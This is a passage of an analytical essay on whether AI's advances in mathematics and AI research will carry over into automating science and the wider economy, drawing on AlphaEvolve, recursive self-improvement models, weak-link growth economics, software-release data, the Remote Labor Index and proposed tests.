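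On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt said that AI research suits current training methods because it is "pretty verifiable". A researcher can change a training program, see whether a score improves, and try again. By April 2026, he had raised his probability of AI fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, as he wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. His case depends more on software engineering (the "SWE" in the title) than on proofs.

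Another comment on Hilton's post argues from the Curry–Howard correspondence, which links proofs to programs, that a superhuman mathematician would almost by definition be a superhuman programmer. This is plausible for programs with an exact specification. But a training program can meet its specification exactly and still produce a poor model, and researchers usually find that out by running it.

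### AlphaEvolve and the 1% saving

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that had improved the training of the Gemini models it was built on. The models propose changes to a program, an evaluator runs and scores each version, and a database stores the promising ones as starting points for further changes. The system works only on problems where a computer can calculate the score.

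Its best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Training a language model consists largely of multiplying matrices. The textbook method for two 2 × 2 matrices uses eight multiplications of individual numbers, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that uses seven. His method also works on 4 × 4 matrices if each is treated as a 2 × 2 matrix of blocks. Applying it twice in this way takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. For 56 years, nobody found a method with fewer that worked for ordinary or complex numbers and could be reused on larger matrices. AlphaEvolve found one that uses 48, for complex numbers.

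That is a saving of 2%. An engineer could apply the method six times to matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, since 4,096 = 4^6. This would reduce the number of multiplications to (48/49)^6, or about 88%, of what Strassen's method needs. But such methods require extra additions and more data movement, which can easily take more time than they save.

Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, also objected that using the method on ordinary numbers could take anywhere from 50 to 144 multiplications, because the method uses complex numbers and multiplying two of them takes three ordinary multiplications. A few weeks later, Jean-Guillaume Dumas and colleagues removed this objection with a 48-multiplication method that doesn't need complex numbers.

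The saving in Gemini's training came from a different piece of work, in which AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications. A chip has only a small amount of fast memory, so a program called a kernel cuts the matrices into tiles and multiplies a few at a time. With tiles 64 numbers wide, a chip multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices loads each number 64 times. With tiles 128 wide it loads each number 32 times, but tiles that are too large don't fit in the fast memory. The technical paper, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov and colleagues, 2025), explains that the system improved the rule for choosing the tile size and left the kernel's mathematical operation unchanged.

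The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so the kernel must have accounted for roughly 5% of the training time, and that is the most Google could have saved by speeding it up further.

For comparison, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, a 1% saving in training time equals about four days of progress.

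The engineering time saved may matter more. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve cut the work on the kernel from several months to days, though Google wrote "weeks" instead of months in its announcement. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. All these figures come from Google. Davis found the engineering results impressive but said he had too little information to evaluate them.

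Later systems have produced larger local gains. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes kernels for Meta that ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast on production workloads and took hours rather than weeks to develop. *CUDA-L2* (2025) reports matrix multiplication 11.4% faster than Nvidia's own automatically tuned library on the A100 chip. If such multiplication took 60% of a training run's time, this speedup would shorten the run by about 6%.

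Google DeepMind's one-year review, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that the payments firm Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna may have had more waste to remove than Google did. The review also describes AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips, but gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

These cases are good evidence that AI speeds up parts of AI research that a computer can score. They mostly involve programming, and engineers can use a faster kernel without needing a new theorem.

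### How strong the feedback has to be

Cunningham and colleagues calculate when such improvements would keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. They measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

Today's algorithms can directly make the next improvements easier or harder to find. Suppose this direct effect is 0.3, meaning that making algorithms 1% better raises the monthly improvement by 0.3%. Suppose also that making algorithms 1% better makes models 0.5% more capable, and that models 1% more capable produce 0.8% more improvement a month. The total effect is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. The monthly improvement therefore grows by only 0.7% when algorithms get 1% better, so progress slows in percentage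 terms. If the effect of capability on research were 1.6 instead of 0.8, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the real values using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Compounded over ten points, productivity would multiply by 2.4 at 9% and by four at 15%.

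The estimate is rough, and they say the return has been increasing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The chain doesn't strictly need such acceleration, because feedback below the threshold still adds to the progress that companies get from buying more chips, and the total could be enough to automate other fields.

The speed of progress also doesn't reliably indicate whether the threshold has been crossed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar model to show that AI can advance rapidly without the feedback amplifying itself, and that amplification can begin before progress visibly accelerates.

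### What AI companies report about their own research

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. But the company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

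The two findings are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). AI would have to do half the work to double the pace, even if it did its share instantly.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI says people still set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention.

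In a test from outside the companies, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second model, tested on only one of the questions, did no better. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and both companies have since released stronger models. Still, the failures suggest that writing and running the code was no longer the hardest part.

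### Mathematics, coding, computing power and judgement

Suppose an AI research project takes 100 days: 10 of mathematics, 30 of coding, 20 of choosing and interpreting experiments, and 40 of waiting for them to run. These numbers are invented. The table shows what happens if AI makes some of the steps instant.

| Steps that AI makes instant | Days left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90 | 1.1 times |
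| Mathematics and coding | 60 | 1.7 times |
| Mathematics, coding and judgement | 40 | 2.5 times |

Mathematics could help more by making experiments unnecessary, which is the computation link applied within AI research. If a theorem halved the waiting time, the project would take 80 days, even if finding the theorem still took ten days.

A commenter on Hilton's post suggested that a superhuman AI mathematician could help researchers design neural networks from principles instead of trial and error. Researchers still lack a complete mathematical theory of why deep learning works, but parts of such a theory already save computing power. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, worked out how settings such as the learning rate should change as a network gets wider. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and reused its settings for one with 6.7 billion, so tuning took only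 7% as much computing power as training the large model. People did that mathematics, and they had to train models to confirm that it worked in practice.

There is much more evidence about coding. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that much of what AI researchers do breaks down into tasks of a few hours. He notes that in 2022 models could do tasks that take a person 30 seconds, and in 2026 they could do tasks that take about 12 hours. But a commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* attributes success on the longest software tasks mainly to how easily they split into pieces that could each go to someone who knows little about the rest. A research project in which every result changes the plan is harder to divide.

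Computing power could limit progress even if AI did all the thinking. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* identifies two obstacles. A fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once, and training each new generation of models may take months. If training takes three months, a company that trains one generation after another can produce at most four a year, however fast it designs them. Forethought finds plausible ways around both obstacles, because better algorithms also make experiments and training faster. A mathematical advance that halved training time would raise the limit to eight a year.

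Judgement is the hardest contribution to measure. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes models that can translate a large program into another programming language in a week but often produce "slop" when asked to do new research from start to finish. It gives the standard explanation that such research is hard to check. The failures in Kirgis and colleagues' study and on FrontierPhysics fit this pattern.

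Most of these figures don't isolate what mathematics contributes. The 9% estimate by Cunningham and colleagues reflects everything AI does for engineers, and Anthropic's 26% covers many kinds of research work. Comparing companies doesn't help much either. A post on Redwood Research's blog said AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's engineering more than OpenAI's, while a reader thought OpenAI's models were more useful for research because they were better at mathematics and algorithms. Both views were impressions. The AlphaEvolve results come closest to separating the contribution of mathematics from that of engineering, and the measured saving in training came from the engineering.

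Hilton thinks companies have prioritised mathematics partly because work on it leads to publicity and to general discoveries about machine learning. These discoveries, like the quick testing of ideas that Hong values, don't depend on any theorem being useful to AI research.

Even if mathematical ability leads to stronger AI models, those models may not be much better at work in other fields. Cunningham and colleagues show that narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, could accelerate while the broad capabilities that most economic work needs do not. Ruthenis makes a similar objection in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*. He accepts that AI research is easy to check, but expects the result to be a model that is very good at improving models in the ways researchers already use.

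A model could thus make its successor much cheaper to train while neither learned anything about how customers react to a price change.

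## From scientific results to economic output

Even if AI speeds up science, an economy produces more only after people turn the new results into goods and services, and much of that work may take as long as before.

Take a company that needs 100 weeks to bring a new battery to market. If five of those weeks are calculation and AI does the calculation instantly, the company needs 95 weeks and works 100/95, or about 1.05, times as fast. If AI instantly does 60 weeks of the work, the company needs 40 weeks and works 2.5 times as fast. In general, when a share s of the time becomes free, the speed-up is

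1/(1 − s)

To finish ten times as fast, the company would have to make 90% of the work instant. Perfecting the 5% further would achieve nothing.

The formula assumes that the company always needs the same amount of each kind of work. But if calculation became cheap, its engineers might simulate more batteries and build fewer prototypes. How much the economy gains from automating one task therefore depends on how easily that task can replace others.

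### Weak links

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If the price of one task falls by 1% relative to another, buyers use about σ% more of it relative to the other. If σ is 0.3 and the price of calculation halves, then for each prototype the company does 2^0.3 = 1.23 times as much calculation but spends 38% less on it. If σ were 2, it would do four times as much calculation and spend twice as much. Tasks are complements if their elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

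Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat the whole economy as a set of complementary tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, develop the same idea. With a finite number of tasks, total output Y is

Y = (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y₁ is the amount of task 1 that people or machines do and α₁ is its importance. Suppose there are two equally important tasks and σ is 0.5. The formula then simplifies to

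Y = 1/(0.5/Y₁ + 0.5/Y₂)

If both tasks are at 1, output is 1. Raising only the first task to 10 raises output to 1.8, and raising it to 1,000 gives almost exactly 2. Improving the first task further adds almost nothing, because the second task now limits output.

Farming shows the pattern on a large scale. Machines made farmers far more productive, food became cheap, and farming shrank to a tiny share of rich economies. William Baumol noticed in 1967 that sectors where productivity grows slowly take up a growing share of spending, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may be constrained by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

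Jones and Tonetti calculate the gain if machines could supply unlimited amounts of some tasks. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

They apply this to software, which is about 2% of American GDP, and to all work that a person could do remotely on a computer, which they take to be half of wages and so a third of GDP. The last column of the table is an additional calculation, which assumes that the displaced office workers double the labour available for the remaining jobs while the amount of equipment stays the same.

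| Elasticity σ | Unlimited software | Unlimited office work | Unlimited office work, and office workers change jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.007 times | 1.14 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.3 | 1.009 times | 1.19 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 4.7 times |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti's main estimate is 0.3. At that value, a machine that did all the country's office work for free would raise output by less than a fifth, or by about half if the office workers found other jobs. Both increases are large by historical standards but small for a technology that does a third of the economy's work.

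Theorems are a much smaller part of the economy than software. If proving them accounted for 0.1% of GDP, an invented figure that is probably too high, unlimited theorems would raise output by about 0.04%. So mathematics can matter to the economy only by making other tasks cheaper or better, as it would if the three links of the chain held.

The answer depends heavily on σ, which nobody can measure directly for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti rely on estimates of how easily equipment replaces workers, which mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that σ must be even lower, because those estimates include the effect of companies automating more tasks.

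A computer chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, companies should be spending a growing share of their income on it. Instead, the share going to computers in American private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. This is good evidence that older computing was a complement to other work. AI may be different because it can take over tasks that earlier computers could only assist with.

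### When most tasks are automated

The same formula gives much larger gains as automation nears completion. With σ at 0.3, unlimited automation of half the economy raises output by 35%. Output is 2.7 times as high when 90% of the economy is automated and 7.2 times as high at 99%, and at 100% the limit disappears. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), by Charles Jones, who co-wrote both weak-link papers, says that large gains have to wait until machines do the vast majority of tasks. Jones notes that people still decide which matrix to invert, even though computers do the inversion extremely fast.

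Jones and Tonetti nevertheless argue that automation has driven most past growth. Machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs, so an economy gains by moving more tasks to machines. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and equipment used) up to 2023. This calculation depends on a history of which tasks machines did each year, which Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic".

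They then simulate a future in which AI automates research as well as production. Research has weak links too, such as laboratory work, which leaves scientists with a backlog of untested hypotheses. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of private business, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. Infinite income is impossible, so the model is no longer realistic by then, but it shows that growth can be very fast despite weak links.

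In the slower simulation, it makes almost no difference for 75 years whether machines will eventually do every task or leave 3% to people. Ordinary growth today is therefore poor evidence that some jobs will always be safe from automation.

### Why the bottlenecks might give way

Critics of this argument mostly accept the formula but think its inputs will change. In a blog post, Coey (2025) points out that production functions aren't fixed. If one sector becomes enormously productive, people have a strong incentive to substitute its output for other things. He grants that code can't replace a house, but software that lets people work from anywhere lets them live where houses are already plentiful, which replaces some building in crowded cities. In the table, unlimited office work multiplies output by 1.19 at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 3.4 at 0.75, so a moderate number of such substitutions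 would make the gain much larger.

Companies may also have to rearrange their work before they benefit. When American factories first bought electric motors, many put one large motor where the steam engine had stood and gained little. The big gains came in the 1920s, after engineers gave each machine its own motor and laid out buildings to suit the flow of work, as the economic historian Paul David described. A laboratory or an insurance company that adds AI to its existing procedures may be at the same early stage.

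Cheap mathematics could also create industries that don't exist today because proofs cost too much. Software companies usually test programs instead of proving them correct. The team that verified seL4, a small operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, needed around 20 person-years for the proofs. If a person-year costs $200,000, that is about $460 a line, too much for nearly any commercial program. At $1 a line, a company could sell medical devices or payment systems with guarantees that nobody offers today. It would still have to test the hardware and check that the formal statement covers what customers care about. There is not yet a clear example of a large industry that cheap proofs have created, so this is a possibility rather than evidence for the chain.

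Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed set of tasks, and forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's model does allow for new ways of doing old tasks, such as tilling soil with an ox or a satellite-guided tractor instead of by hand, but it leaves out entirely new tasks. Adding them would be awkward, because each new task in such a model is another potential weak link and could even reduce output. Real companies don't adopt new tasks that make them poorer, so the objection has merit, but the omission alone can't justify the 30% forecast.

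Most of the gap comes from disagreement about timing. The blog post predicts earlier automation by companies than Jones and Tonetti do. On Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040*, researchers who study AI trends discuss growth reaching 10% a year by 2035 and describe the spread of AI so far as "extraordinarily fast". By contrast, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites an estimate from Jones and Tonetti's work that output will be only 4% higher by 2040. These forecasts depend mainly on how quickly AI learns the remaining tasks, which the weak-link formula takes as given.

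### Science may not have to come first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that AI will affect the economy mainly by doing ordinary jobs, and that it will do many of them before it can fully automate research.

From 1988 to 2022, American output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year. Private research and development and public research each contributed about 0.2 percentage points, so together they account for about 20% of the growth. About half of the growth came from capital deepening (giving each worker more equipment), and the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

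This probably understates the value of research, because companies buy more equipment when better machines are available. In a standard growth model that Aghion and colleagues describe, a lasting rise in productivity leads to further investment, and the total effect on output per worker is the original rise divided by labour's share of income. If that share is 0.6, as Erdil and Barnett assume, research would account for 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 points, or about 35% of the growth, which is well above 20% but still less than half.

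They also compare the effects of more research and more labour on output. A 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, which they think is around five times the effect of 1% more research. If those figures held for a tenfold increase, ten times the labour would make output four times as large (10^0.6), while ten times the research would raise it by about a third (10^0.12). Even if 1% more research raised output by about 0.3%, a much more favourable assumption, ten times the research would only double output. Nobody has observed changes of that size, so the comparison is rough at best.

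Their other argument is based on the tasks researchers do. They took 14 tasks of medical scientists from an American survey of occupations and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of them, including writing papers and grant applications, but for only one of the five most important. The most important task was handling toxic materials safely. To do the whole job, an AI system would need to run experiments, use specialised equipment and manage long projects with other people. They argue that by the time a system could do all this, it could already do most other jobs.

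The labels are partly guesswork. They classify planning and directing studies as needing more than reasoning, though AI systems now do some of the planning. The list includes no task as purely intellectual as proving theorems, so mathematics could be an exception to the rule. There is still a persuasive case that fully automating science is at least as hard as automating many ordinary jobs. If so, broad automation could happen before science is fully automated, and the growing use of AI in offices would not be evidence that automating mathematics had caused it.

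### From code to products

Software is the best place so far to look for weak links, because programmers have used powerful AI longer than most people and leave detailed records. Mert Demirer told MIT Sloan that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a whole day.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share their work. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year were probably using AI privately. The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

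| Output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work still needed to review changes and prepare releases. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next. This is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, though the two figures measure different things.

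The effect on usage was even weaker. The number of new apps grew, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces studied. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find the good ones.

Counting releases could understate the benefit, because each release may now contain more improvements. The data also omit most of companies' internal software, and developers who adopt AI may differ from others in ways that matching can't correct for. Even so, the study is the most direct evidence of weak links in AI-assisted work. It counts against the claim that automating mathematics would quickly lead to automating science and the economy, because software resembles mathematics more than most work does, and much of the gain in writing code is already lost before release.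 The study provides little evidence about whether mathematical training improved the tools.

### Companies and freelancers

Surveys of companies are harder to interpret than records of what programmers release. Some measure only the share of companies reporting that AI has had any effect on their earnings, so the result can stay flat even while the companies that already benefit double their gains. Competition may also force companies to pass savings on to customers, whose benefit would not appear in company earnings.

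The US Census Bureau asks businesses of all sizes whether they use AI. A bakery that writes its adverts with a chatbot counts as much as a bank that automates its lending, so the survey measures how many businesses use AI, not how much work AI does for them.

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can do paid work from start to finish. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers were paid to complete, such as animated adverts, floor plans and data analysis. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

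When the test came out, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that less than a year later Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8%, nearly twice the score of the next model. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then. In one project, a client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier ones, but the prongs holding the stone looked unprofessional. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen.

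An AI judge missed many such failures, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects while human judges accepted 6.3%. To catch the fake bathroom, a judge has to open the model in design software and look at its shape, which AI agents still do badly. This supports Hilton's view that work is harder to automate when checking it takes skill. Project length mattered little, and the AI models did no worse on the projects that had taken people longest.

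Fable 5's score is low compared with the mathematical results of the same summer, when the best system in First Proof solved seven of ten research problems. The two tests have different standards, so the gap can't be used to estimate how many years economic automation will lag behind mathematics. Scores have also risen sixfold in less than a year, so 15.8% may not be a lasting limit. But even a perfect score would leave much of the economy untested, because the index excludes physical work, direct contact with clients and anything that takes a long time to evaluate. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) adds that the index's projects are too well defined for high scores to imply that AI could do all the work of a profession.

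Some freelance work may already be changing to suit AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork published in November 2026, finds that clients are combining tasks in new ways and AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more work. Larger budgets fit the critics' expectation that cheap AI creates demand for new kinds of work. They also fit the weak-link view, if clients are paying people to do what AI can't. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the first interpretation. Telling the two apart would require knowing what the extra work was for.

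## What observations would tell the views apart, and what depends on the answer

An observation favours one view over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. Everyone in the dispute already expects AI to prove more famous theorems, so another such proof would not settle whether automating mathematics leads to automating anything else.

The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely. Suppose the probability that AI settles another Millennium Prize problem by 2030 is 0.95 if the chain holds and 0.95 if it fails. Suppose also that a model trained only on mathematics has a 0.6 probability of becoming much better at planning biology experiments if the chain holds, and 0.15 if it fails. All four numbers are invented. The ratios are

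theorem: 0.95/0.95 = 1
biology: 0.6/0.15 = 4

Someone who starts at even odds should stay there after the theorem but move to 4 to 1, or an 80% probability that the chain holds, after the biology result. If the model doesn't improve at biology, the ratio is 0.4/0.85 = 0.47, and the probability falls to 32%. The experiment is worth running because either result would change the estimate.

For METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, estimated the chance that AI progress would triple its pace before 2029. The median was 20% for the specialists and 8% for the superforecasters. Neither group thought it would learn much if AI beat people at RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, because many of them already expected that by 2027. But when they assumed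 that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, while the specialists' barely changed, at 20.5%. These numbers are only suggestive because the groups were so small.

It helps to decide in advance what a result would mean. In the online discussion *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, one participant wrote that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2023 would have pointed to transformative AI well before 2030. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* argued that a medal for a language model would mainly show that such models were getting better at proofs, while creative problem-solving would suggest progress towards broader usefulness.

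Some mathematical results could still be informative by that standard. In August 2026 OpenAI released an example of a non-sofic group, an infinite structure that no finite one can approximate. The example built on earlier work by Andreas Thom, who told The Washington Post that the new concepts had emerged when people engaged with the proof, so "it's not yet the AI that does it". If an AI system also supplied the concepts, it would be doing something that other sciences need too.

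### Five tests

The critics of the chain also disagree about whether other fields lag mainly because their results are hard to check or because they need new experiments. A good test should also distinguish between these explanations. The predictions below are suggestions, since few people on any side have made predictions this specific.

| Test | If the chain holds | If expensive checking causes the lag | If the need for new data causes the lag | Who could run it, and by when |
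|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model on mathematics alone and test it in other fields | Gains in most fields, which grow with more mathematics | Gains mostly on answers that a program can mark | Better analysis of results, but no better forecasts of new experiments | An AI company, or a university with an open model, by the end of 2027 |
| Register calculated predictions before anyone measures | Methods that AI derives from known laws match experiments | Progress where a more accurate calculation can serve as a check | Methods fitted to measurements stay ahead | Chemistry institutes, by 2028 |
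| Time the delay between mathematics and each other field | Short delays everywhere | Longest where checking is expensive | Longest where experiments are necessary | Independent testing groups, every year from 2027 |
| Give stronger AI to some laboratories at random | Many more confirmed findings, even with the same equipment | More findings where a quick test can confirm them | Few more findings without extra laboratory capacity | Public research funders, by 2030 |
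| Hold computing power fixed in AI research | Faster progress on a broad range of tasks | Faster progress on scored benchmarks only | Progress slows until new outside data arrive | AI companies, by the end of 2027 |

### Training on mathematics alone

Earlier experiments trained fairly small models and tested them on questions that a computer could mark. A more decisive experiment would use three copies of a leading model. One would get extra reinforcement learning on mathematics, another the same amount on code, and the third none. Each copy would then write research plans and forecast the results of finished but unpublished laboratory experiments. Experts would compare the plans without knowing which copy wrote them.

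The copy trained on code is a control for the effect of training on any hard task. If the copy trained on mathematics gains 8 points on the research plans and the copy trained on code gains 7, only 1 point is due to mathematics in particular.

The test should also vary the amount of mathematics in training. In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, Hilton expected models to rely more on specialist intuition as they moved beyond human level, which would limit what carries over to other fields. On that view, moving from school problems to Olympiad problems might help a model with chemistry, but moving on to research problems would not. Steady gains at every level would count against his view. If the gains levelled off early, or the copy trained on code did just as well, the case for transfer from mathematics would look weak.

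### Predictions registered in advance

Suppose a team calculates how strongly 200 materials that nobody has made will bind carbon dioxide. It gives each figure a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time and deposits the list with a third party. A separate laboratory then makes and measures the materials. About 190 of the results should fall inside their ranges. If only 150 do, chemists still have to measure everything, because they couldn't have known in advance which 50 predictions were wrong.

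Two contests already work much like this. CASP has asked researchers since 1994 to predict the shapes of proteins before experimenters release them, and the Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre has held blind tests of crystal structure prediction for small molecules since 1999. To test the computation link, entrants would also have to state whether they had fitted their method to measurements and whether it relied on a mathematical result that AI had found.

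Transition metal compounds would be a demanding test, because Microsoft's Skala only matched older methods on them. If a method derived from the equations alone came within 1 kilocalorie per mole of the measurements, the claim that such fields need new data would be much weaker. If every winning method in 2028 still learned from experimental data, the computation link would look weak, although a later theorem could strengthen it again.

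### The order in which fields fall

Long delays in automating other fields would count against the claim that automating mathematics leads to automating science and the economy, but they wouldn't show what caused the delays. Fields that need experiments, such as medicine, often also have results that are expensive to check. Fields with only one of these obstacles would best show which one causes delays.

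| | No new experiments needed | New experiments needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to check | Writing software to an exact specification | Finding a catalyst for a fast reaction |
| Expensive to check | Writing a history from published archives | Choosing a treatment for a slow disease |

If AI masters catalyst research years before it masters writing history, the main obstacle is probably the difficulty of checking the work. The opposite order would suggest that the main obstacle is the need for experiments. The catalyst test should let AI direct human technicians, so that a lack of robots isn't mistaken for a lack of scientific ability. All four fields also need a common standard, such as experts preferring the AI's work to a professional's at least half the time, at no higher cost.

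It is reasonable to measure the delay from October 2026, when AI systems between them solved all ten of First Proof's problems. Hilton's lag of two to five years or more would then end between late 2028 and late 2031, or later. He was counting from a much higher standard of mathematics, though, so the lag may not have started yet. If AI were doing most office jobs by the end of 2027, he would be wrong from either starting point. But short delays would not show that advances in mathematics had caused the others, since rising general ability could explain both.

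### A trial in working laboratories

Few scientists would agree to give up AI for two years, so a trial would have to compare ordinary AI tools with much stronger ones. Large randomised trials with scientists are possible. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) randomised 34,340 preprints across 150 fields to test whether AI feedback led authors to revise their papers and, within a year, to use language models in their own writing. But sending comments on a draft is much easier than changing how a laboratory works.

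A research funder could divide 200 research groups into four equal sets. One would get stronger AI, one would get twice the laboratory capacity, one would get both and one would get neither. Suppose the groups with neither average two findings in two years that an independent laboratory can confirm. If analysis was holding the groups back, stronger AI alone might raise that average to five. If experiments were holding them back, AI alone might raise it only to 2.2 and extra capacity alone to three, while both together might raise it to six, because AI would help choose what to do with the extra capacity. All these figures are invented.

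This would test the step from reasoning to experiments but would not isolate mathematics, because the stronger system would be better at many things.

### AI research with a fixed number of chips

Whether AI research can speed up without more chips depends on to what extent better thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this using data on staffing and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, but got opposite results from their two methods.

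Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used much more of it per researcher. This gives an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6, so each could easily replace the other. But the best models also grew, and improving them took larger experiments. If computing power becomes four times cheaper but an experiment on a model close to the best ones needs 16 times as much of it, each experiment costs four times more. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, the elasticity was indistinguishable from zero, meaning that extra researchers can't make up for missing experiments at all.

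The study had only 27 yearly observations and assumed that every company's research computing was a third of its training computing. More data of the same kind probably wouldn't settle the question, because chips got cheaper and models got larger at the same time.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which companies randomly vary the research labour and computing power each team gets. That would be expensive, so they propose using AI agents as the extra labour. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so it has plenty of AI labour to allocate. An even cheaper option is for companies to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

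A company could also randomly assign models to its teams. Anthropic, for instance, could give its next two models to different teams for a few months and compare the gain in productivity with the 15% threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To isolate the effect of mathematical training, it would need to give some teams a model with extra mathematical training and others an equally capable general model. If the teams with the mathematical model were no more productive, the AI-research link would have to depend on something else, such as coding.

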